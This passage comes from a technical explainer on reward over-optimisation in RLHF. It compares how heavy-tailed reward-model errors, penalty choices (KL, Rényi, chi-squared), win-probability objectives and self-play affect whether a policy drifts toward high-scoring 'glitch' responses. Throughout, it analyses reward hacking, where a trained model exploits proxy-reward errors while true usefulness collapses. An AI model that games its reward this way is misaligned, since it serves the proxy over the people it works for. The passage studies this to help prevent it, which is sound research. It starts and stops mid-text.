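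For three combinations of dataset and answering model, they report the skewness of the scores (how lopsided their distribution is) separately for correct and wrong answers, which gives 36 distributions. In 26 of them, the longer tail is on the low side. The largest skewness toward high scores is 0.41, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution and about 100 for the scores in the three-response example. Heavy-tailed curves also fit little better than light-tailed ones. For wrong answers scored by one 8-billion-parameter model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test in 45% of cases and Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails, in 48%. A skewed normal curve, which is light-tailed, passed in 67%.

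Optimisation still went wrong. Yano and colleagues studied best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Correct answers usually scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were usually more spread out; both were true in 71% of cases. With few draws the higher average decides the winner, and with many draws the wider spread does. For normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

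N = exp((μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²))

On one set of school mathematics problems, a reward model's scores had a mean of −2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for correct answers, and a mean of −4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for wrong answers. With these values, the formula gives a crossover at about 22 draws.

The table compares accuracy at 32 and 8,192 draws for three of the reward models, both overall and in the cases that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking.

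| Reward model | All cases, 32 draws | All cases, 8,192 draws | Hacking cases, 32 draws | Hacking cases, 8,192 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 RB2, 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

More draws helped overall, and the steep falls on the right partly reflect how the cases were chosen, since a case counts as hacking when accuracy eventually declines. Still, true quality can collapse without any heavy tail. This happens because these reward models make larger errors on wrong answers than on correct ones, a dependence between error and quality that Theorems 4 and 6 exclude.

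### Making the tail heavy on purpose

Because ordinary reward models look light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially to see how they would affect training. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to follow instructions. The proxy reward came from a Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model trained on human comparisons. As a stand-in for true utility, they used scores from a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which was not used in training.

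After bringing the proxy reward to a standard scale, they raised its size to a power κ and kept its sign:

new score = sign(U) × |U|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10

This never changes which of two responses scores higher, but it stretches the gaps between high scores enormously:

| Original score | κ = 6 | κ = 8 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
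| 3 | 729 | 6,561 | 59,049 |

If the original scores are normal, the new tail falls like exp(−x^(2/κ)/2), which is heavy for every κ above 2.

Training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt, here four, and those that score above the group's average are made more likely. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps. The penalty was either KL divergence or a Rényi divergence of order 2 to 10, always with a weight of 1. Every ten steps, the researchers evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

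In the runs with a KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the evaluator's score rose at first and then collapsed. With the original scores (κ = 1), this gap between the proxy reward and the evaluator's score did not appear. Under the Rényi penalties, the evaluator's score typically rose and then levelled off, at every order and every κ. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a few extreme rewards that dominate the updates and pull the policy toward quirks of the proxy, with little increase in KL divergence.

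The result fits the theory, but it is better described as severe over-optimisation than as a direct observation of catastrophic Goodhart. The collapse came as the divergence grew, whereas the policies in Theorem 1 stay very close to the reference. The comparison between penalties is also uneven. Both had a weight of 1, but for any given policy a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty was stricter. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the damage.

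The power transformation lengthens the tail, but it also squeezes the scores of ordinary responses together. At κ = 8 the difference between a score of 0 and one of 0.5 almost vanishes, so the policy has little left to learn from on typical text. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so in a group of four no response can land more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the group's mean, however high its score. Where this step applies, a score of 59,049 has hardly more influence than one of 1,024, and the loss of information about ordinary responses may explain much of the collapse.

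As a check, Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavy in a different way, by adding zero-mean random noise to the original scores. The evaluator's score again rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They describe no runs with a KL penalty for this check, so we can't tell whether KL would have failed. Zero-mean noise is also a gentler test than real reward error. A policy can learn to exploit a glitch because it gets a high score every time, and random noise gives no response that kind of lasting advantage.

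In their last experiment, they trained a policy without any artificial transformation, in a setting where a current reward model gives very high scores to some nonsensical outputs. The rewards still developed a heavy upper tail, which was heavier under the KL penalty than under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. A separate reward model's score rose at first under both kinds of penalty, then fell under KL and stabilised under Rényi. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore still have extreme errors on other outputs, and training can lead the policy to those outputs.

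### What a Rényi penalty limits

The difference between the penalties follows from the form of the best policy. With a KL penalty, the density ratio grows exponentially with the score. Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 5.1 gives the best policy when a Rényi divergence of order α > 1 must stay within a fixed budget:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) × max(0, U(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

The formula comes from maximising the reference policy's average of U × w, where w is the density ratio, while w averages 1 and the average of w^α stays below a limit. At the optimum, U − t must be proportional to w^(α − 1) wherever w is positive, and solving for w gives the formula. Responses that score below the threshold t get no probability, and t is set so that the average of w^α reaches its limit. If the limit is high enough to allow all the probability to go on the top-scoring responses, the best policy does that instead.

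With t = 0, the density ratio for a response scoring 10,000 is 10,000 times that for a response scoring 1 at order 2, and 22 times at order 4. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the factor is e⁹⁹⁹⁹, a number with more than 4,000 digits. The Rényi solution also exists in cases where the KL-penalised objective has no maximum. At order 2 it needs only a finite variance, which the 1/x³ power law has.

Theorem 5.2 puts a figure on how far the proxy reward can rise within a fixed budget when its tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale:

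gain in mean U ≤ C × (2^(1/θ) × (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

D is the Rényi divergence, C measures the spread of the reward, and c depends only on α and θ. The bound is of little use as a numerical estimate. For κ = 8 and order 2, the constants in the proof allow a gain of about 12 million times C when D is zero, even though the actual gain must then be zero.

More importantly, the theorem is about U and guarantees nothing about V, as the three-response example shows. Chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the order-2 Rényi divergence, is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. If the objective is the new policy's mean U minus (λ/2) times the chi-squared divergence, the best density ratio is 1 + (U − mean U)/λ, where this mean is taken under the reference policy, provided the ratio is positive for every response.

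| Penalty weight (β or λ) | Glitch probability, KL | Glitch probability, chi-squared | Mean V, KL | Mean V, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.0006 | 0.098 | 0.0999 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0011 | 0.031 | 0.0999 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.010 | nearly 0 | 0.0998 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.10 | nearly 0 | 0.0989 |

The two weights multiply different quantities, so equal weights don't mean equally strict penalties. But glitches take over abruptly under KL and only gradually under chi-squared, which gives a developer far more room for error. The policy doesn't become more useful than the reference, whose mean V is 0.0999, in either column. Glitches raise the average reward above what good responses score, and changing the penalty cannot correct that.

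A guarantee about true utility requires some knowledge of the errors. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, proved one while studying robots that plan by searching for actions with a high learned reward:

|gain in V − gain in U| ≤ (standard deviation of X) × √(chi-squared divergence)

The gap between the two gains equals the covariance of the error and the density ratio under the reference policy, so it is at most the product of their standard deviations. This bound holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite. It also shows that if we know only that the errors may vary as much as the scores do, no policy can guarantee an improvement, and the safest choice is to stay at the reference. This is the case in the three-response example, where the standard deviations of error and score are both about 100 and the error's is very slightly larger.

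In Bakshi and Bose's simulated robot tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models still predicted 75–97% of held-out comparisons correctly. The safest remedy they tried was a chi-squared penalty set to match the spread of the errors, which they estimated from 100 ranked pairs of plans. On two tasks it kept 86–94% of the starting policy's return, so the robots would still have done slightly better without searching. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports more encouraging results. Across five test environments, chi-squared penalties often prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties did, and they also did better in RLHF.

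### What an order-preserving transformation leaves unchanged

Rényi and chi-squared penalties keep the score and change how training penalizes moving away from the reference. Replacing the score with a hard win rate would deal with the power transformation more directly. A hard win rate is the share of comparisons in which a response scores higher than its opponent, whatever the margin. If two responses score 2 and 1, the transformation at κ = 8 changes their scores to 256 and 1, but the first still wins. The transformation never changes the order of two scores, so it leaves every hard win rate unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-N sampling, which also depends only on the ranking.

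This doesn't extend to win probabilities computed by applying a sigmoid to score differences. The transformation raises the probability that the response scoring 2 beats the one scoring 1 from 0.73 to almost 1, and lowers the probability that a response scoring 0.5 beats one scoring 0 from 0.62 to 0.50.

A hard win rate also preserves every mistake in the ranking. In the three-response example, a glitch beats a good response whether the reward model scores the glitch at 10,000 or at 2. The wrong answers selected in Yano and colleagues' experiments were ranked first, so counting wins instead of points would have selected the same answers.

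## What does a bounded win probability against a fixed opponent prevent?

The policies in Theorem 1 reach a high average score because a response that almost never occurs can add an enormous amount to it. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so if that limit applies to each response separately, a rare response can add little to the average, and those policies can no longer raise it this way.

### Where the limit is placed

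Suppose a developer applies the sigmoid to the average reward and maximises

sigmoid(E[U]) − β KL(π ‖ π0)

Kwa and colleagues point out that this still fails when U is heavy-tailed. By Theorem 1, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so the objective can come arbitrarily close to 1. A policy within δ of 1 must have a KL divergence of at most δ/β. Policies near the best possible value must therefore be close to the reference policy, so a light-tailed true utility can barely rise.

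Bounding the win probability is worse than leaving the objective unbounded. With an unbounded objective, training can keep making progress by increasing reward and KL divergence together, and true utility might increase too. With the bounded objective, once the sigmoid is close to 1, training can improve only by reducing the KL divergence.

If the sigmoid is applied to each response's reward and the policy maximises the average of sigmoid(U), a response that the policy gives one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to that average. In the power-law example, 0.02 nats was enough to raise the mean score from 1.5 to about 16.5, by producing scores above 10,000 one time in a thousand. That change raises sigmoid(E[U]) from 0.82 to almost 1, but it raises the average of sigmoid(U) by less than 0.0003, because every score is at least 1 and so already has a sigmoid of at least 0.73. At β = 0.1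 the penalty for the change is 0.002, which is more than the gain, so the policy does worse than the reference.

### From log-odds to win probabilities

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a family of objectives that contains both ordinary RLHF and the bounded alternative. The policy's response y meets a response y' from a fixed opponent μ, and training maximises

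E[Ψ(P(y beats y'))] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. They call the family ΨPO.

One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y' are r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over the opponent's responses gives r(y) minus a constant, so this choice gives the ordinary RLHF objective. It has the same optimum as Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

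Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.73 adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9963. At a win probability of 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never gives the losing response, whatever the KL weight. The observed win probability can be 1 even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response and annotators compare the pair three times, there is a 51% chance that they choose it every time. Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF suffers less from this in practice because reward models fit such data imperfectly and therefore give finite scores. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no reward model.

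Their remedy is a bounded Ψ, and the simplest is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. This version is called identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward for a response is now g(y), its average win probability against the opponent, and the best policy has the familiar form:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z

Suppose the reference policy is also the opponent and gives two responses equally often, one of which always beats the other. Each response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as 0.5, so the winner has g = 0.75 and the loser has g = 0.25. The winner's new probability is sigmoid(0.5/β), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. If the objective used log-odds instead, the probability would be 1 in all three cases.

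Azar and colleagues also compared DPO and IPO on four responses with a uniform reference policy. Response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Response 1 beats response 2 99% of the time, but beats responses 3 and 4 only 25% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1, which they attribute to response 1's 99% win rate over response 2. Direct calculation doesn't fully support that explanation, because response 4 has higher average log-odds than response 1 against a uniform opponent, 0.82 versus 0.60. The effect they describe does appear if response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.9999. Response 1's average log-odds then rise to 1.75, above response 4's, while its average win probability rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5000, below response 4's 0.69.

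IPO doesn't need reinforcement learning. For each recorded comparison, it subtracts the log of the loser's density ratio from the log of the winner's, and minimises the squared error between this difference and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. IPO's loss therefore rises once the difference passes the target, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the difference grows.

The proof that the IPO loss leads to the right policy assumes that the opponent can produce every response the reference policy can. Azar and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, where annotators compare only the first two. The loss then fixes only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so a policy that gives the third response nearly all the time can still minimize it. The guarantees below therefore apply to the best policy under the objective, and may not hold for a model trained with the IPO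 loss.

### What the limit guarantees

When the opponent is the reference policy, the average of g over that policy's responses is exactly 1/2, because two independent draws from the same policy are equally likely to win. Several guarantees follow from this average and g's maximum of 1, whatever mistakes the preference model makes.

A small change in the policy can bring only a small gain. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average under two policies differs by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), so

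win probability ≤ 1/2 + √(KL/2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a win probability of at most 0.60, and 0.0002 nats allows at most 0.51. With a heavy-tailed score, a policy could reach any average score at either divergence.

An optimal policy also exists at every β, since Z is an average of numbers between 1 and exp(1/β) and can't be infinite. Its distance from the reference policy has a limit too. The reference policy has a win probability of 1/2 and pays no penalty, so the optimal policy must satisfy

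win probability − β KL ≥ 1/2

The win probability is at most 1, which gives KL ≤ 1/(2β).

For a single response, the density ratio under the optimal policy is exp(g/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(1/β). Z is at least the exponential of the average of g/β, which is exp(1/(2β)). It follows that

density ratio ≤ exp(1/(2β))

At β = 1, no response can become more than 1.65 times as likely as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the limit is 148 times, so a response with a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model stays below 1.5%. At β = 0.01 the limit is about 5 × 10²¹ times, which is too large to provide any protection.

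The average of 1/2 matters as much as the maximum of 1. Dividing every score in the three-response example by 10,000 also puts them all between 0 and 1, but this only changes the units. The policy that was optimal at a KL weight of 1,000 is now optimal at 0.1, and it still produces glitches 69% of the time. A glitch now has a reward of 1, and a good response has a reward of 0.0001. A response that beats most of the others must have a high win probability, so win probabilities can't be compressed this way.

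The limit depends on the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the optimal policy for any fixed opponent, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also treats the opponent and the reference policy as separate choices. If the reference policy beats the opponent with probability m, the argument above limits the density ratio to exp((1 − m)/β). When the reference policy beats the opponent only 10% of the time, the limit at β = 0.1 rises from 148 to about 8,100. The opponent is fixed here, whereas in self-play it also learns.

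### Hard comparisons and best-of-n

The limit on the density ratio is much tighter when every comparison has a certain winner and no two responses tie. The win probability g(y) is then the share of the reference policy's responses that y beats, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, solved this case exactly. The constant is

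Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

The largest density ratio is exp(1/β)/Z = 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))). For small β, this ratio is about 1/β, the win probability is about 1 − β, and the KL divergence is about log(1/β) − 1. At β = 0.01, no response can become more than about 100 times as likely as it was before optimization.

This is far below the general limit because, in a strict ranking, many responses win almost as often as the top one, and the extra probability is spread across all of them. The general limit is almost reached when one rare response has a win probability close to 1 and nearly all others have win probabilities close to 1/2.

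Best-of-n sampling gives almost the same policy. The best of n draws has density ratio n g^(n−1), which is at most n. Its win probability is n/(n + 1) and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Setting n = 1/β gives a close match:

| β | n | Win probability, optimal policy | Win probability, best-of-n | KL, optimal policy (nats) | KL, best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
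| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 5.91 |

Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n's win probability is always less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same KL divergence. Lowering β under this objective is therefore much like drawing more samples and keeping the best one, and each halving of β adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence.

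A similar limit holds when the policy gets several attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same win probability as the reward but counts only the best of k attempts. In its formula for the optimal policy, the largest density ratio is 1/β plus a constant smaller than 1 for every k.

All these formulas assume that there are no ties and that each response is rare. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n values are only upper bounds when either assumption fails. With two equally likely responses, for example, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and its win probability never exceeds 0.75. Under the penalised objective, ties can instead push the policy much further from the reference, as in the three-response example.

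### The three-response example

Suppose that in the three-response example the response with the higher proxy reward always wins, and a tie counts as half a win, the convention that Beirami and colleagues use. With reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, the win probabilities are

- g(ordinary) = 0.9/2 = 0.45
- g(good) = 0.9 + 0.0999/2 = 0.94995
- g(glitch) = 0.9999 + 0.0001/2 = 0.99995

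Glitches beat good responses by only 0.05. In the optimal policy, the ratio of glitches to good responses is

(0.0001/0.0999) × exp(0.05/β)

and the ratio of ordinary to good responses is (0.9/0.0999) × exp(−0.49995/β). Together these give every probability:

| KL weight β | Probability of a glitch | Win probability | Mean V | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
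| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 2.81 |
| 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 8.73 |

Maximising win probability against a fixed opponent raises mean V from the reference policy's 0.0999 to 0.997 at β of about 0.05, whereas maximising the raw score never made the policy more useful than the reference. Good responses can gain probability under this objective because their win probability is far above the average of 1/2.

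The improvement disappears under strong optimisation. As β falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the win probability rises from 0.95 to 0.998 while mean V falls from 0.997 to 0.04. Below β of about 0.0055, the policy is less useful than the reference. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes IPO as resolving over-optimisation in DPO. The bound does remove the over-optimisation that comes from infinite log-odds, but over-optimisation still occurs here with every payoff below 1.

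The size of the glitch's score has no effect on the table, and making glitches rarer helps only a little. If they occurred once in a million instead of once in 10,000, the KL weight at which they overtake good responses would fall from 0.0072 to 0.0043.

How close comparisons are treated makes a much bigger difference. Real reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score. If tiny score differences unrelated to quality strictly rank the responses within each group (good, ordinary and glitches), the best good responses win almost as often as glitches do. If the preference model instead applies the sigmoid to score differences, a good response beats an ordinary one only 73% of the time, while a glitch still beats both with near certainty. The win probabilities are then 0.477 for ordinary responses, 0.708 for good ones and 0.99995 for glitches.

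| KL weight β | Mean V, ties count half | Mean V, strict order | Mean V, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.99 | nearly 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.98 | nearly 0 |
| 0.0001 | nearly 0 | 0.37 | nearly 0 |

As β falls, the policy under a strict order remains useful until β is close to 0.0001, the glitches' reference probability. The sigmoid version fails at a much larger β. Its maximum is also 1, but it still reflects part of the huge gap in scores, which puts glitches 0.29 ahead of good responses. Two objectives with the same bound can therefore fail at KL weights that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

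A cap on the proxy reward that makes glitches tie with good responses would protect the policy at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that when genuine and exploitative responses earn the same reward, the penalised optimum keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy. With a cap of 1 in this example, the policy would produce one glitch for every 999 good responses however small β became, and mean V would approach 0.999. But the developer would have to know where to set the cap, because with a cap of 2, glitches would again earn the highest reward and would come to dominate the policy's output as β fell.

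### Strong optimisation and heavy-tailed errors

The failure at small β can also occur with more than three responses. The optimal policy for a win probability is a mixture of the policies in Theorem 5, which keep only responses with U ≥ t, so the theorem applies to it too.

1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(g/β)/Z. With hard comparisons, g never falls as U rises, and the same is true of this factor.
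2. Any such factor can be built from steps. Start with its lowest value for every response. Then, at each threshold t where the factor rises, add the amount of the rise to all responses with U ≥ t.
3. Multiplying the reference probabilities by a single step, and rescaling them to add up to 1, gives the policy that keeps only responses with U ≥ t. The optimal policy is therefore a weighted average of the reference policy and these threshold policies.
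4. As β falls, the weight moves to higher thresholds. In a strict ranking, let q be the share of the reference policy's responses that a threshold excludes. The reference policy and all thresholds that exclude less than q have a combined weight of at most exp(q/β)/Z, or about (1/β) exp(−(1 − q)/β), which goes to zero for every q below 1. At β = 0.01, the thresholds that keep more than the top tenth of responses have a combined weight below 0.005.

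The optimal policy's mean true utility is the same weighted average of E[V | U ≥ t]. Under the conditions of Theorem 5, which include independent, heavy-tailed error, that expectation returns to the reference policy's mean as t grows. As β goes to 0, the optimal policy's mean true utility therefore returns to that level while its win probability goes to 1, which is catastrophic Goodhart even though the proxy never exceeds 1. The argument also covers the sigmoid version, because a response's average win probability still rises with its score.

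For a sense of scale, suppose true utility is standard normal and the error follows the 1/x³ power law. The reference policy's mean V is 0. By approximate calculation with a strict ranking:

| KL weight β | Win probability | KL divergence (nats) | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 12.8 | 0.04 |

The last row corresponds to picking the best of a million samples. This failure requires the policy to move steadily further from the reference, whereas the policies in Theorem 1 needed almost no KL divergence. A developer who watches the KL divergence would see that movement, and one who stops early would keep most of the benefit, but the win probability would not reveal the failure. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) makes this point about best-of-n, whose win probability approaches 1 as n grows,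 however inaccurate the reward model is. In unfavourable cases, the shortfall in true reward from best-of-n can grow roughly with √n over the same range.

If errors are independent of true utility, the result can't be worse than the reference policy at any β. A better response is at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one, so E[V | U ≥ t] is never below E[V], and neither is any weighted average of these values. The three-response example falls below the reference level only because its errors depend on quality, since the reward model overrates only useless responses.

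The favorable results for light-tailed error also carry over through the same mixture. Under the conditions of Theorem 6, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β falls. With exponential error and standard normal V, mean true utility again levels off at 1, but the win-probability objective has an optimal policy at every β, unlike the raw-score objective. Replacing the score with a win probability thus changes how much KL divergence a given failure requires, but the tail of the errors still determines which responses rank highest.

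## What changes when the policy plays against itself?

A policy's win probability against a fixed reference policy soon approaches its maximum. In the three-response example, with ties counting as half a win, a policy that gives only good responses wins 95% of its comparisons, so glitches can add at most five percentage points. An opponent that improves along with the policy removes this limit, because the policy then has to beat good responses as well as ordinary ones. This makes training more effective when the preference model is right, but it also leads the policy to exploit any mistake in the model more strongly.

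### The preference game

Munos and colleagues define a game between two players who each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the other player's. Preferences are antisymmetric (one response's win is the other's loss), so the two payoffs always add up to 1, and a policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. The objective is

max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π')

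so a policy is worth what it earns against the opponent that does best against it. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent could always be a copy. A policy that does guarantee 1/2 loses on average to no other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

Voting theorists knew this solution long before language models existed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Kreweras and Fishburn on "maximal lotteries", which are probability distributions over candidates that no other distribution beats on average. If one candidate beats each of the others in a majority of comparisons, it receives all the probability. In the three-response example, that candidate is the glitch, so without a penalty, the policy that solves the game always produces the glitch.

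With the penalty, each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

P_β(π beats π') = P(π beats π') − β KL(π ‖ π0) + β KL(π' ‖ π0)

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. An equilibrium exists by the minimax theorem, because the win probability is linear in each policy and the penalty is convex. There can't be two because the penalty is strictly convex, which makes an equilibrium policy the only best reply to itself. If two different policies were both equilibria, each would score less than 1/2 against the other, which is impossible because their scores add up to 1.

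This proof does not depend on the distribution of the proxy reward. The ordinary RLHF objective can lack a maximum when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, but the regularised game always has a solution.

### The case for a moving opponent

One reason to use the game is that it can handle cyclic preferences. In the earlier example of three groups of people, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues then change the group sizes slightly. If the group that prefers B to A shrinks to 32.3% and the others grow to 33.8%, the equilibrium moves to 33.8% A, 33.8% B and 32.3% C. A Bradley-Terry reward model now scores A slightly above the others, and a policy that maximises this score without a penalty gives A every time. If the same group is instead slightly larger than the others,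 the policy gives B every time. A KL penalty would make this switch less extreme, but the reward model's ranking would still depend on a tiny difference in group sizes.

Reward models also depend on which responses annotators compared. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win probability against the responses in the comparison data. Suppose the three groups are equal in size but half the responses in the data are C. Then A has the highest average, 0.54, because it beats C. If half are A instead, B comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. A preference model estimates the three pairwise probabilities separately, so with enough data the mix of responses doesn't affect its estimates.

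The strongest argument concerns people who disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability sigmoid(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how sharply choices follow utilities. They compare a method's average utility with the best that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence. For the game, the best policy does better by a factor of at most

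(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5 the factor is 2.53, so the equilibrium policy achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. For ordinary RLHF, the worst-case factor can grow exponentially with s. The proof relies on the moving opponent, which can pick any policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy must win at least half its comparisons even against that policy, and linear bounds on the sigmoid convert this win rate into a bound on average utility.

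This guarantee assumes that the win probabilities are those of real users. In the three-response example they are not, because the preference model wrongly predicts that glitches beat everything else.

### The equilibrium condition and its bounds

Suppose for a moment that the opponent's policy π' is fixed. The best reply then has the usual exponential form, with the win probability against π' as the reward. At the equilibrium the opponent is π* itself, so

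π*(y) = π0(y) exp(P(y beats π*)/β) / Z

The unknown policy π* appears on both sides of the equation, because each response's reward depends on how often π* gives the other responses. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm and several later algorithms all aim to satisfy this equation.

Two bounds follow. A player at the equilibrium could switch to the reference policy and pay no penalty. Since that can't be an improvement,

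1/2 − β KL(π* ‖ π0) ≥ P(π0 beats π*) ≥ 0

and so KL ≤ 1/(2β), the same limit as for a fixed opponent. For a single response, the density ratio is exp(P(y beats π*)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1 because it averages exponentials of numbers that are never negative. Therefore

density ratio ≤ exp(1/β)

When the policy plays against itself, the limit is exp(1/β), the square of the exp(1/(2β)) limit against the fixed reference policy. At β = 0.1 it rises from 148 to about 22,000, and at β = 0.05 from about 22,000 to 485 million. The limit rises because Z can be much smaller. The reference policy wins half its comparisons against itself, which keeps Z large, but it may lose almost every comparison against π*.

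### The three-response example

Let a, b and c be the equilibrium probabilities of ordinary, good and glitch responses. As before, the higher proxy reward wins and a tie counts as half, so the win probabilities against π* are

- ordinary: a/2
- good: a + b/2
- glitch: a + b + c/2

Since a + b + c = 1, good responses lead ordinary ones by (1 − c)/2, and glitches lead good responses by (1 − a)/2. The equilibrium condition becomes

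b/a = (0.0999/0.9) × exp((1 − c)/(2β))

c/b = (0.0001/0.0999) × exp((1 − a)/(2β))

The danger comes from the larger lead that glitches have over good responses when the opponent always gives good responses. That lead is 0.5. Against the reference policy, which gives ordinary responses 90% of the time, it is only (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05. At β = 0.1, the increase from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the odds of a glitch relative to a good response by exp(4.5), or about 90. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by about 8,100.

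| KL weight β | Ordinary | Good (also mean V) | Glitch | KL divergence (nats) | Glitch, fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.838 | 0.084 | 2.16 | 0.0016 |
| 0.07 | 0.068 | 0.525 | 0.407 | 4.08 | 0.0020 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.783 | 6.80 | 0.0027 |
| 0.01 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | 9.21 | 0.13 |

For the second row, substituting a = 0.078 and c = 0.084 into the right-hand sides gives about 10.8 and 0.10, which match b/a and c/b.

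At β = 0.05, the fixed-opponent objective reaches its best mean V, 0.997. The self-play game at the same β produces 78% glitches and a mean V of 0.107, close to the reference policy's 0.0999. The game's best mean V at any β is about 0.85, near β = 0.11. As β falls from 0.07 to 0.05, ordinary responses become more common again. Good and ordinary responses both lose to glitches, so once the opponent produces mostly glitches, a good response's win probability is only 0.11 higher, and the objective favors good responses only slightly over ordinary ones.

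Equal values of β don't mean equal amounts of optimisation, though. At β = 0.05 the game's policy is 6.80 nats from the reference and the fixed-opponent policy only 2.30. Gölz and colleagues prove that the penalised equilibrium is also the equilibrium when both players face a hard KL limit equal to that policy's own divergence, so we can compare the two objectives at equal KL divergence instead:

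| KL divergence (nats) | Glitch, fixed opponent | Glitch, game | Mean V, fixed opponent | Mean V, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
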